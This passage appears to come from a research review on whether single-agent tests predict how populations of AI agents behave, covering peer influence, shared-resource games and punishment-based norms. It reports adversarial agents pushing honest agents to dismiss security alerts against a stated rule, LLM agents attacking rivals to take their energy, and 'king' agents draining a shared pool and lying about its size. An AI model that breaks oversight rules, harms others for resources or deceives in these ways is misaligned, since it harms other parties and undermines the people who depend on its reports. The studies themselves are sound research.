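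Invented histories worked well when the prompt explicitly forbade agents to dismiss an alert if a required audit record was missing. An agent alone almost never broke this rule. With six silent committed agents present, the honest agents dismissed the alert 1.1 per cent of the time, close to the single-agent method's forecast of 1.0 per cent. When the committed agents argued, the rate rose to 4.9 per cent, which was 3.9 points above the forecast from recorded populations. These results are weak evidence for choosing between the methods, since almost any sensible forecast would have been near zero.

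All the population results come from one 8-billion-parameter model that was prompted to match its partners. Magistrali and Shani also screened models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, but these gave probabilities so close to 0 or 1 on nearly every alert that their responses varied too little to calibrate. It is therefore unknown whether the 0.18 error would recur with a different model.

### Showing agents one another's reasons

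In the experiments so far, honest agents saw one another's choices but not the reasons for them. Magistrali and Shani also tried showing the reasons, which looked at first like a good defence. On the first alert, three arguing adversaries raised dismissal by 21 points when honest agents' reasons were hidden, but lowered it by 2 points when the reasons were visible. The attack had a smaller effect with visible reasons in all eight paired runs.

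A more careful test on the second alert complicates this. The researchers copied each population after 15 rounds and continued it both with and without six adversaries. In a control, they replaced the honest reasons with random words of the same length.

| Honest reasons | Dismissal without attack | Dismissal under attack | Runs captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 |
| Genuine | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 |
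| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 |

A run counts as captured when at least five of the six honest agents dismiss at the end of three successive rounds. Showing agents genuine reasons cut the effect of the attack from 14 points to about 3, but it also made them dismiss more often without any attack. These populations therefore started closer to capture and reached it sooner than populations shown random words. The defence would look successful if it were judged only by the change under attack.

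Experiments on debate show why a test of peer influence also needs a condition without peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five GPT-4o agents answered exam questions, and those who disagreed then reconsidered. When agents had no information about the others, 37 per cent of answers changed. This rose to 47 per cent when they saw the others' answers and 51 per cent when they also saw the reasoning behind them. A tester who compared only the answers before and after the debate would have attributed all the changes to the peers.

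Reasoning raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions to 45.9 per cent, from 42.2 per cent when agents reconsidered alone. But across all the questions, the majority vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time in both conditions, so better individual answers did not produce a better group answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used a similar control with three small models and found that debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reconsidering alone.

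Batra and colleagues also found that a peer's reasoning generally influenced an agent more than the peer's answer alone, though this varied by model. The same text had a different influence when they attributed it to the agent reading it instead of to another agent. Counting which agents chose each answer would not reveal either effect.

### One neighbour and a group

Yang shows that even a precise measurement of social influence can mislead if it is made in the wrong situation. The coupling gain, γ, measures how far an agent moves towards a neighbour's opinion. The tester varies the neighbour's opinion between 0 and 100, holds everything else fixed, and fits a line to the agent's answers. The slope is γ, so an agent with γ = 0 ignores its neighbour and one with γ = 1 fully adopts its neighbour's view.

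Yang then had groups of six agents exchange written arguments and measured how far apart their opinions were at the end. Before running the groups, Yang had also measured the "group pull", which is how far one agent's opinion shifts when it reads arguments from a group that disagrees with it.

| Model | γ, one neighbour's number | Group pull, written arguments | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
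| DeepSeek | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The range in the last column covers all three models that stayed divided. Judging by γ, DeepSeek groups should have converged most readily and Claude groups least, but the reverse happened. Group pull correctly separated the two models that converged from the three that stayed divided. A random guess would have a one in ten chance of picking the right two, so this result alone is modest. Across 16 models, the correlation between group pull and final spread was −0.70, so group pull accounts for about half of the variation in final spread. Mixtral 8x22B had a high group pull, but its groups stayed divided.

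The measurements differ in the number of neighbours and the form of their opinions. Replacing a single neighbour's number with a written argument raised GPT-5.5's response from 0.18 to 0.35 and lowered DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.27. Showing five numbers instead of one raised Claude's response from 0.15 to 0.42. No single correction would turn γ into the group pull for every model.

Yang also proves that γ would not fail in this way if agents added up or averaged their neighbours' influence. An agent that moves towards one neighbour would then also move towards five who agree. DeepSeek moves towards one written argument but hardly at all towards a group of them, so it must be combining them in some other way. Across 15 models, those with a higher γ tended to have a lower group pull, but this pattern is less certain (p = 0.07).

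The group pull still comes from a single agent, so Yang's result is a reason to make the test resemble the group, but not to measure responses only inside a running population.

An agent's certainty when tested alone also does not show how it will respond to others. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Gemma 27B gave the same answer every time on 99.95 per cent of sarcasm questions, yet it changed its answer more readily than any other model after reading a peer's explanation. Across models and tasks, greater certainty went with greater susceptibility to peer influence.

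### Other forecasts made in advance

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, used one agent's responses to forecast how groups would behave, and registered the forecast before running any groups. In each group, 32 Llama 3.1 8B agents judged whether climate claims were true, and each agent read only some of the others' messages. To make the forecast, Fukushima showed a single agent 31,824 randomised sets of messages. Its responses implied that groups would always escape a wrong consensus if agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages.

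The forecast was wrong. Over 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when 24 of the 32 agents began with the right answer, it won 28 to 45 per cent of the time.

Fukushima traced the failure by running every set of messages from the groups through the single-agent formula. The measured influence of the messages was right, but the starting lean was wrong. With no messages to read, agents had favoured the correct answer about 72 per cent of the time on the calibration claims, but only 54 to 63 per cent of the time on the four claims used in the groups. Once Fukushima fitted the lean separately for each claim, the formula reproduced the results closely.

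That repair came after the fact. A stronger test used Qwen3 8B, with single-agent measurements taken separately for each claim before the groups ran. In 15 of 16 conditions, the method correctly classified whether the group would end up right, end up wrong, or go either way depending on its starting point. Fukushima later revised the calculation, but without using any group results. This is the best evidence that invented histories can be enough, provided the tester uses the same claim and the same full prompt as the group.

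A forecast can also fail because its equation assumes a different kind of group from the one that forms. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) publicly registered a formula for 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents choosing among 16 positions. One reward drew the agents to a target position, and another drew them away. The formula was derived from theory, not from measured responses, and predicted that the agents' distance from the target would change smoothly with the two rewards. It applied only if the agents stayed spread out, but they bunched together in all 72 runs. Small changes in the rewards usually had no effect or moved the whole group, and near the point where the group switched positions, the outcome depended on chance.

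El and colleagues fitted a model to records of running groups, and it also predicted opinions on new questions and in new networks. But such records can mislead about causes. When Fukushima reanalysed such records, groups that started with more correct agents usually ended up correct, largely because their questions were easier. Within a single question, the correlation between starting with more correct agents and ending up correct was only 0.04 to 0.27. A tester can avoid this problem by assigning the histories at random.

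Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, used the same records and found that predicting each agent's next opinion more accurately does not guarantee a better forecast for the group. The group forecast builds on its own earlier predictions, so early errors affect all the later ones. In earlier tests, information about past opinions had seemed to improve forecasts for one model and worsen them for another. When Itkin fixed the method and tried it on 24 new statements, this contrast did not reappear in forecasts that began at the start of a run.

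Predictions described as "fixed in advance" were recorded in different ways. Magistrali and Shani kept their forecasts in their own archive, without outside registration. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) calls its predictions pre-registered but acknowledges that each entered the project's repository together with its result, so the repository cannot show that the prediction came first.

### Matching the test to the group

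A single-agent test should use the task, wording, payoffs and order of options that the group will see. It should show the agent responses from as many others as it will see in the group, and in the same form, whether numbers, choices or written arguments. It should also include realistic combinations of the agent's own past choices and those of others. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such features, including memory and persona, one at a time until the predicted and actual group behaviour agree.

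Magistrali and Shani did not establish why their invented histories failed on the second alert. The model could have responded differently inside the population, or the invented histories could have been unlike the ones that arose there. Replaying recorded histories would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would run populations without adversaries, save every prompt, and give each prompt to a fresh agent on its own. They would then use the same simulator to make three forecasts, one from the invented histories, one from the replayed histories and one from the population's own records. They would have to publish all three forecasts before adding any committed agents. The tasks should produce a wide range of outcomes in several models.

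If the invented histories forecast as well as the records, a tester would not need a population. If only the replayed histories matched the records, the tester would need a population to find out which histories occur, but could still measure the responses on one agent. If the replay also failed, something outside the prompt must be affecting the agents. Fukushima's replay makes that look unlikely, but the software has to be the same in both settings. Magistrali and Shani found that reusing earlier computation, a common way to speed up a model, could change the probability of an answer by 0.04 even when the prompt was identical.

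## Whether restraint shown alone survives competition for scarce resources

Suppose a lake can hold 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double by the next month, up to that limit. One agent can take 12 tons a month indefinitely, because the remaining 88 grow back to 100. Five agents that take 12 tons each remove 60 and leave 40, which double to 80. Their second catch leaves 20, which double to 40, and in the third month they take all that remains. If they took 10 tons each, they would leave 50, which would double to 100 every month.

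Each agent in this example behaves the same in a group as it does alone. A solo test that recorded the monthly catch would therefore have predicted each agent's catch in the group exactly, and anyone who knew the growth rule could have multiplied that catch by five to work out whether the lake would survive. Recording only that the lake survived the solo test would not have been enough, because a lone agent could take up to 50 tons a month without harming it.

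Competition can also change how much an agent takes. Once the total catch has reached 50 tons, each further ton taken now means two fewer next month. A lone agent would lose both of those tons, so even a selfish one does better to wait. If five agents share next month's catch equally, an agent that takes one more ton now loses only two fifths of a ton later. With n agents it loses 2/n tons, which is less than the ton it gains when n is 3 or more. An agent's catch when alone therefore doesn't show whether it holds back out of consideration for others or only to catch more later.

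*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) analyses several populations that draw on one resource. At equilibrium, the resource shrinks as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it never runs out.

### Learning to fight over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied how scarcity changes what agents learn. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a set number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

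Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the long-term reward for taking action a in situation s. After an action brings reward r and leads to situation s′, the algorithm adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. The number α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It treats the other agent as part of the environment.

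After 40 million steps of training, Leibo and colleagues measured how often the agents fired while both were in the game. They fired often when apples grew back slowly and a hit removed a rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. The learning algorithm was the same throughout, so the difference came from the training conditions. Training an agent alone would not have revealed this, because it would have had no rival to fire at.

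### One harvester and twelve

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used the same kind of learner in a game where agents gather apples and can destroy the supply. An apple's chance of growing back in any step is 10 per cent if more than four apples remain nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the game restarts.

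A single agent learned to harvest efficiently without destroying its supply. With twelve agents, individual scores were a poor guide to the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. Here N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in a game, and Rᵢ the total reward of agent i:

- efficiency, the reward of the whole group per step, ΣRᵢ / T;
- equality, 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), which is 1 if all agents earn the same;
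- sustainability, the average step at which agents collect their apples, which is late if the apples last;
- peace, the average number of agents in play, since an agent that a rival hits with its beam sits out for 25 steps.

For about the first 900 games, the twelve agents were too clumsy to use up the apples. They then became so good at finding apples that they emptied the map about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games, they used their beams more, which kept some agents out of play and let the apples recover. Efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. Without the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the game.

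The lone agent's results are hard to compare with the group's because the lone agent had a small map and the group had a large one. A solo run on the large map would have been uninformative, since the researchers had designed it so that one agent could not empty it. The twelve agents also learned together from scratch, so none had a habit of restraint to lose. To test whether restraint survives, researchers would have to train an agent alone and then put copies of it on a shared map. If they kept the weights fixed, a collapse would show the effect of having more agents and of unfamiliar situations. If they then let the copies continue learning, any further change would show the effect of the new incentives.

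Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of incentives. Only one of the twelve agents could use the beam, and it learned to keep the others out of part of the map. It harvested that territory sustainably, while the others generally depleted the rest. All twelve used the same learning algorithm, but only the agent with the beam could expect to benefit from the apples it left unpicked.

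### Agents that dislike inequality

Changing what the agents want can also protect a resource. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave some agents an aversion to unequal rewards. They started from a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

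The sums run over all the other agents. The first penalty, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, applies when others earn more than agent i. The second, which they compare to guilt, applies when others earn less. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if one agent in a group of five earns 10 and the other four earn 5 each, guilt lowers the top earner's utility only to 9.75, but envy lowers the utility of each of the other four to −1.25.

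In a game played over time, agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so the researchers compared the agents' running totals, in which each reward counts for less as time passes.

Groups of five agents played two games. Harvest resembles the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, except that the beam fines its target 50 points and takes 1 point from its user. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. Ordinary learners did badly in both games.

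In Cleanup, groups in which every agent felt guilt learned to keep the river clean, with two members doing most of the cleaning. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much. The fines destroyed a great deal of reward. Guilt needed to be widespread because selfish agents exploited the guilty ones.

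A lone agent has nobody to compare itself with, so both penalties disappear and U equals r. The envious, guilty and selfish agents would then have the same goal, so a solo test could not distinguish them on that basis. Even knowing each agent's α and β would not be enough to predict the population's behavior without knowing how many agents have each disposition and whether the task calls for work or abstention.

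### The same lake with language models

The lake at the start of this section comes from GovSim, the simulation by Piatti and colleagues described earlier. The fish stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use equivalent arithmetic.

The 2024 survival rates are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full year in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47, GPT-4 Turbo in 40, Qwen 110B in 20 and GPT-4 in 7. The other eight models in the main results never did. The models did better with fish than with sheep or factories, so the description of the scenario affected the results even though the growth rule stayed the same.

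Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the groups' failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a harvest. If they are right, the solo test of choosing a sustainable harvest predicted group survival so well because it measured the skill those groups lacked. The test would become less useful once most models had that skill and groups failed for other reasons.

Newer experiments on a similar resource support this explanation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 that doubled each round up to that limit. The agents could not talk to each other. In one version all four were equals, and in the others one agent moved last, after seeing what the rest had taken. A "boss" had the same $30 limit as everyone else, while a "king" could take everything that was left. In the final version, the king also announced the size of the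 pool and could lie about it.

The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all twelve rounds, with five runs per figure.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

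Borah also gave these six models written tests, and all scored at least 82 per cent on choosing a sustainable amount. In groups of equals, the scores correlated with survival (R² = 0.55), but this depends on o4-mini, which had the lowest score and was the only model whose groups collapsed in that setting. In groups with a boss or king, the scores were only weakly related to survival. For example, GPT-4o mini scored 100 per cent, yet its groups collapsed in the first round or two under a king.

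The near-perfect results among equals do not mean the problem in GovSim is solved. Each of Borah's agents earned one point for every $3 it took and a quarter of a point for every $1 left. Taking $3 therefore gained an agent a net of only a quarter of a point in that round, and the group would have earned most by taking nothing. In GovSim, an agent that takes no fish earns nothing.

These payoffs also make the kings' behaviour hard to explain as intelligent selfishness. Suppose each of the other three agents takes $15, leaving $75. A king who takes it all earns 25 points and ends the game, while one who takes $15 earns 20 points and can do so again in the next round. Every model chose the sustainable plan at least 92 per cent of the time when given this kind of choice as a written question. In the game, the GPT-4o mini kings took 96 per cent of what the others had left.

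A better solo test could probably have caught this. The tester would give one agent the king's instructions and a record of what the other three had taken, then ask how much it wanted. For GPT-4o mini, one question might have been enough, since the pool usually collapsed in the first round. The written tests failed because they had the agent name a sustainable amount, but the pool's survival depended on how much an agent would take when it could take everything.

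### What talk and arithmetic add

Piatti and colleagues measured the effect of conversation by removing it. With the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of runs, agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 per cent compared with agents that could. The models and the growth rule were the same in both conditions, so conversation explains the difference.

Piatti and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a certain amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. They relate the idea to the moral principle that one should ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models of the time could not work out. Testing the limit and the moral question separately would show how much each contributed.

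The principle also works for agents that don't use language. *Kant-Q* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, with an algorithm that searches for the action an agent would want everyone to take. On a simplified version of the GovSim fishery, five such learners settled on catching 10 tons each and kept the lake at full yield for all twelve months.

The result depends on the other agents following the same rule. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the fishery survived fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35 tons. In some runs the established agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. The newcomer had also missed the earlier conversations, so its instructions may not explain the whole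 decline.

### When holding back is fatal

An agent that takes too little can also fail. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), ten agents must eat a fixed amount of fish each day, and a run ends when the first one starves or the stock collapses. The fish left after each harvest, R, grow to

R + rR(1 − R/K),

where K = 300 is the most the lake can hold. Growth is fastest at half that level, where it adds 75r fish per round. In the harsh lake r is 0.2, so the ten agents can take at most 15 fish a round indefinitely. In the rich lake r is 0.6 and they can take 45.

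Gupta and colleagues first simulated agents that followed simple numerical rules. Altruistic groups, which fished less, lasted longest in the harsh lake. In the rich lake, mixed groups lasted longest, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, which starved even though fish were plentiful. A tester who always preferred the agent with the smaller catch would therefore choose the wrong one for the rich lake.

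The altruists and selfish agents differed in how often they punished others as well as in how much they fished, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of fishing. The selfish agents punish less according to the text, but more according to the list of parameters. The researchers also chose settings close to the point of collapse, where small differences in behaviour matter most.

They then ran the simulation with seven language models, giving each agent a short principle such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In the harsh lake, altruistic principles helped the larger models survive longer, while the smaller ones collapsed early with either kind of principle. In the rich lake, smaller models often did better when they started with selfish principles.

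Gupta and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in survival time each factor explained. In the rich lake, the choice of model explained 28 per cent and the share of altruists 2 per cent. In the harsh lake, the model explained 6 per cent, the share of altruists about 2 per cent, and the interaction between the two 11 per cent. An operator who had checked only the agents' stated principles would have known little about how long the agents would survive. However, these were only the starting principles, which the agents rewrote every round.

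Communication again made a large difference. In further runs with three of the models, groups lasted 16 rounds on average when agents could neither see others' efforts and payoffs nor vote on a shared rule. Seeing efforts and payoffs raised the average only to 18, while voting alone raised it to 27. The published averages imply about 23 rounds with both, so seeing what others earned may have shortened survival when agents could also vote, perhaps because they copied whoever was taking the most.

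In some shortages, no level of harvesting is sustainable. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of foraging. Agents spent energy at every step and died when they ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt listed these actions but included no instruction to survive.

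Masumori and Ikegami found that agents alone on the grid foraged competently, and that groups with plenty of energy shared it and reproduced. For a harder test, they put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no further supply. Standing still costs one unit per step, so each agent could last about 20 steps, or roughly twice as long with the other's energy. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and both Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83 per cent of trials.

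When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. The published percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, in which case attacks fell from five to one. A difference this large would occur by chance alone about 8 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, a tester who calls the situation a game could greatly underestimate how often agents attack.

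These attacks are better evidence of disposition than most of the fishery results, because all the models faced the same shortage with the same number of agents. Their solo foraging scores could not have shown who would attack, since there was nobody to attack. But a tester could measure the first response with only one live agent and a scripted neighbour.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran much longer simulations, in which agents had to maintain their energy and resources. Five simulated towns ran for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population. Because there was only one town for each set of models, it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to the models and how much to chance.

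### Whether more capable agents manage better

In GovSim, larger models generally did better, but greater capability can also make an agent a more effective competitor. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger Q-networks fired at each other more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey.

The researchers' explanation is that extra capacity helps agents learn the harder behaviour, which differs between the two games. When agents collect apples, hitting the other agent takes skill, while collecting peacefully requires little attention to it. In Wolfpack, coordinating is harder than hunting alone. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a payoff table would not show that extra capacity makes agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other.

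The newer model did no better in Borah's results either. Groups of GPT-5 agents did as well as GPT-4o groups when the agents were equals or had a boss, but with a king they failed in every run, while GPT-4o groups always survived. This is only one comparison, under a rule that gave one agent the power to destroy the resource for everyone.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) argues that the answer depends on capacity, the number of agents a resource can serve at once. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a limited resource. Six small language models, the largest with 410 million parameters, forecast demand. Johnson made the population more sophisticated by mixing models, letting agents learn from rewards, and letting them form groups. The most sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one when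 capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less often when it was greater.

When the resource could serve only one device, the population with all three additions overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds. In the simplest population, each agent tried to use the resource with probability C/N (capacity divided by the number of agents), here one in seven, which produces an overload in about 26 per cent of rounds. That probability already matches average demand to capacity, so the simple agents did better partly because their designer chose a good setting. The experiment also tests added learning and diversity more than intelligence. Johnson reports that larger commercial models did worse in the same game, but gives no figures.

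Some failures come from agents thinking alike. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate how well identical agents can divide a set of options when each chooses independently with the same probabilities. For N agents and K options, the chance that all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Identical agents choosing independently have at most a 50 per cent chance of all picking different options when there are two agents and two options, and about a 4 per cent chance with five of each. Greater skill cannot raise this limit unless something distinguishes the agents, such as a role or a number. Otherwise they may all rush for the same resource, as Anthropic's agents did when they flooded the job queue.

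Yuan and colleagues tested two ways of reasoning in GovSim, with no communication between agents. Agents that tried to predict one another and respond caught 207 in total. Agents that used their own role and the shared situation to work out who should do what caught 400. Both groups had the same information, so neither the supply of fish nor the lack of communication explains the difference.

Agents can also fail to share a resource even when sharing would serve their own interests. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents produce surplus electricity by day and need power at night. Each must keep its own supply running, which a healthy common reserve would help it do. But the agents drew so much from the reserve that they undermined their own goal, which the paper attributes to poor coordination.

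Groups of agents can also underuse a resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* describes agents that were slow to return to a service after it had recovered. A related test in the 2026 experiment compared groups whose members each received a different number with groups whose members all received the same one. Both kinds of group chose each option about equally often overall, but the groups with different numbers completed more jobs because their members spread out better.

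## How sanctions create and maintain norms among learning agents

The envious agent that protected the apples in Harvest fined its neighbours because its designers had given it a dislike of inequality. Most agents have no such motive, and punishing others usually requires them to give something up. An explanation of a norm that relies on punishment therefore has to cover why agents punish as well as why they comply. If the explanation lies in each agent's dispositions, a tester can find the norm by examining one agent. But it may lie instead in what the group happened to punish earlier, and then two groups of identical agents may end up with different norms.

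### Who pays for punishment

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 agents with two inherited traits, boldness and vengefulness. An agent that has a chance to cheat knows the probability S that any given agent will see it, and it cheats if S is below its boldness. The cheater gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Each agent that sees the cheating punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. For each punishment, the cheater loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. High-scoring agents have two descendants in the next generation, average ones have one, and low-scoring ones have none.

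If average vengefulness is V, a cheat can expect 19SV punishments. Cheating therefore pays only if

3 > 9 × 19SV, which means SV < 1/57.

When S, the chance that any given agent sees another cheat, is one half, a vengefulness of 4 per cent is enough to make cheating a losing choice. But agents lose 2 points each time they punish, while those that leave punishment to others lose nothing and get the same protection. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* describes the result, in which boldness fell at first because agents were vengeful, then vengefulness became rare, and finally boldness recovered and the norm collapsed. Two of Axelrod's five runs ended with boldness near its maximum and no vengefulness.

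Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. Agents could now also punish anyone they saw ignoring a cheat, at the same cost and with the same vengefulness. An agent that ignores a cheat saves 2 points but can expect 18SV punishments from the remaining agents, so punishing the cheat pays if

2 < 9 × 18SV, which means SV > 1/81.

Enforcement therefore pays once enough agents enforce, and with the metanorm every run ended with high vengefulness and little cheating.

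Punishing bystanders also lowers the punisher's own score. Axelrod avoided this problem by using one trait for both kinds of punishment. In *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, the willingness to punish bystanders dwindled when it was a separate trait. A replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, found that the two traits did not need to be linked. Running Axelrod's model for longer or slightly changing its parameters can also reverse his results, so the model is more useful for showing how a metanorm could work than for predicting that one will last.

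Under Axelrod's definition, given in lecture slides by Mintz-Woo (2010), a norm exists in a group to the extent that its members usually act in a certain way and others often punish them when they don't. A tester could measure how readily one agent cheats (its boldness) and how readily it punishes cheating (its vengefulness) by giving it chances to do both. Those measurements would predict the agent's next move, but not whether the norm would survive, because which traits spread depends on how the other agents behave.

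### Why a rule need not be useful

The result of Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, published in 1992, follows from a similar comparison. Suppose an agent that complies with a rule gives up a benefit c, while a violator loses p with probability q. In its simplest form, the condition for compliance to pay is

qp > c.

The same reasoning applies to enforcement. If an agent loses k by punishing, and loses p with probability q′ by failing to punish, it does better to punish when q′p > k. Neither inequality includes the rule's benefit to the group. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) repeats Boyd and Richerson's examples of behaviours that punishment can maintain, which include wearing neckties, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives.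 Anagnou and Salge note that the behaviour a group enforces depends on historical accident, so different groups enforce different customs.

Because q is a property of the group, an agent tested alone faces q = 0 and has no reason to follow a rule that it obeys only from fear of punishment. A solo test would overstate how often the agent breaks useful rules in a group, and it would miss the agent's compliance with harmful ones.

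### A poisonous berry and a pointless taboo

Köster and colleagues studied how agents learn to enforce and obey a rule. They trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played in each 1,000-step game. Each agent had its own neural network, which started with random weights and learned from the pixels around the agent.

Agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat. One kind is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, each berry earns only 1 point. Once the agent has eaten two berries at this lower reward, it has lost more than it gained from the poisonous one, even without punishment. This is hard to learn because by the time the loss begins, the agent has eaten many other berries and may have met several other agents.

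An agent can also fire a beam that costs it 20 points and its target 35. Under a taboo, an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, although it cannot see the change itself. Anyone who hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The researchers compared three conditions:

- no rule, so that agents never become marked;
- a useful rule, with a taboo on the poisonous berry;
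- the useful rule plus a pointless one, with a second taboo on a harmless berry.

Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the useful rule, they soon spent less time poisoned, and the group eventually earned more than it did without a rule, even after subtracting the rewards lost to punishment. By the inequality above, no taboo berry is worth eating if the chance of punishment is greater than 4/35, or about 11 per cent. For the poisonous berry, punishment helped mainly because it came sooner than the poison's effects.

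For part of the training, groups with both rules earned the most points, even though the pointless rule makes agents give up a good berry and each punishment of a marked agent lowers the group's total by 20 points. Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learned. The agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid taboo berries.

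The second taboo sped up the middle step. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so violations of the pointless rule gave agents more practice at enforcing the useful one. As punishment became quicker and more certain, agents more easily connected the loss with the berry they had just eaten. In later training, groups with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

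The advantage in earnings was temporary. It was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods, but only in the fourth and fifth after correcting for the ten comparisons. The researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them. They acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment would evolve without this reward.

### Reading a norm from one trained agent

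Köster and colleagues also tested their agents individually. They took copies from different stages of training, switched off learning, and placed each copy in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. They measured how long each copy took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent, up to 30 steps.

The results matched the agents' behavior in groups. Agents trained with two taboos avoided both forbidden berries, including the harmless one, even when no other agent was there to punish them. They also avoided the poisonous berry more than agents trained with one taboo, and punished marked agents more readily. Across the 15 populations trained with only the taboo on the poisonous berry, those whose agents punished more in early tests ate fewer poisonous berries in later tests (r = −0.86). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.46) and could be due to chance.

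So testing one trained agent alone can reveal a norm that its group has already taught it. At the start of training, the same test would have shown only random movements. The test also does not show whether the norm would last without enforcement, because the agents could not learn in the empty room. Anagnou and Salge, drawing on work by Westra and Andrews, distinguish norms that need continuing enforcement from those that persist after it stops. To tell which kind this was, the researchers would have to remove the beam and let the agents continue learning together.

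### Learning what the group punishes

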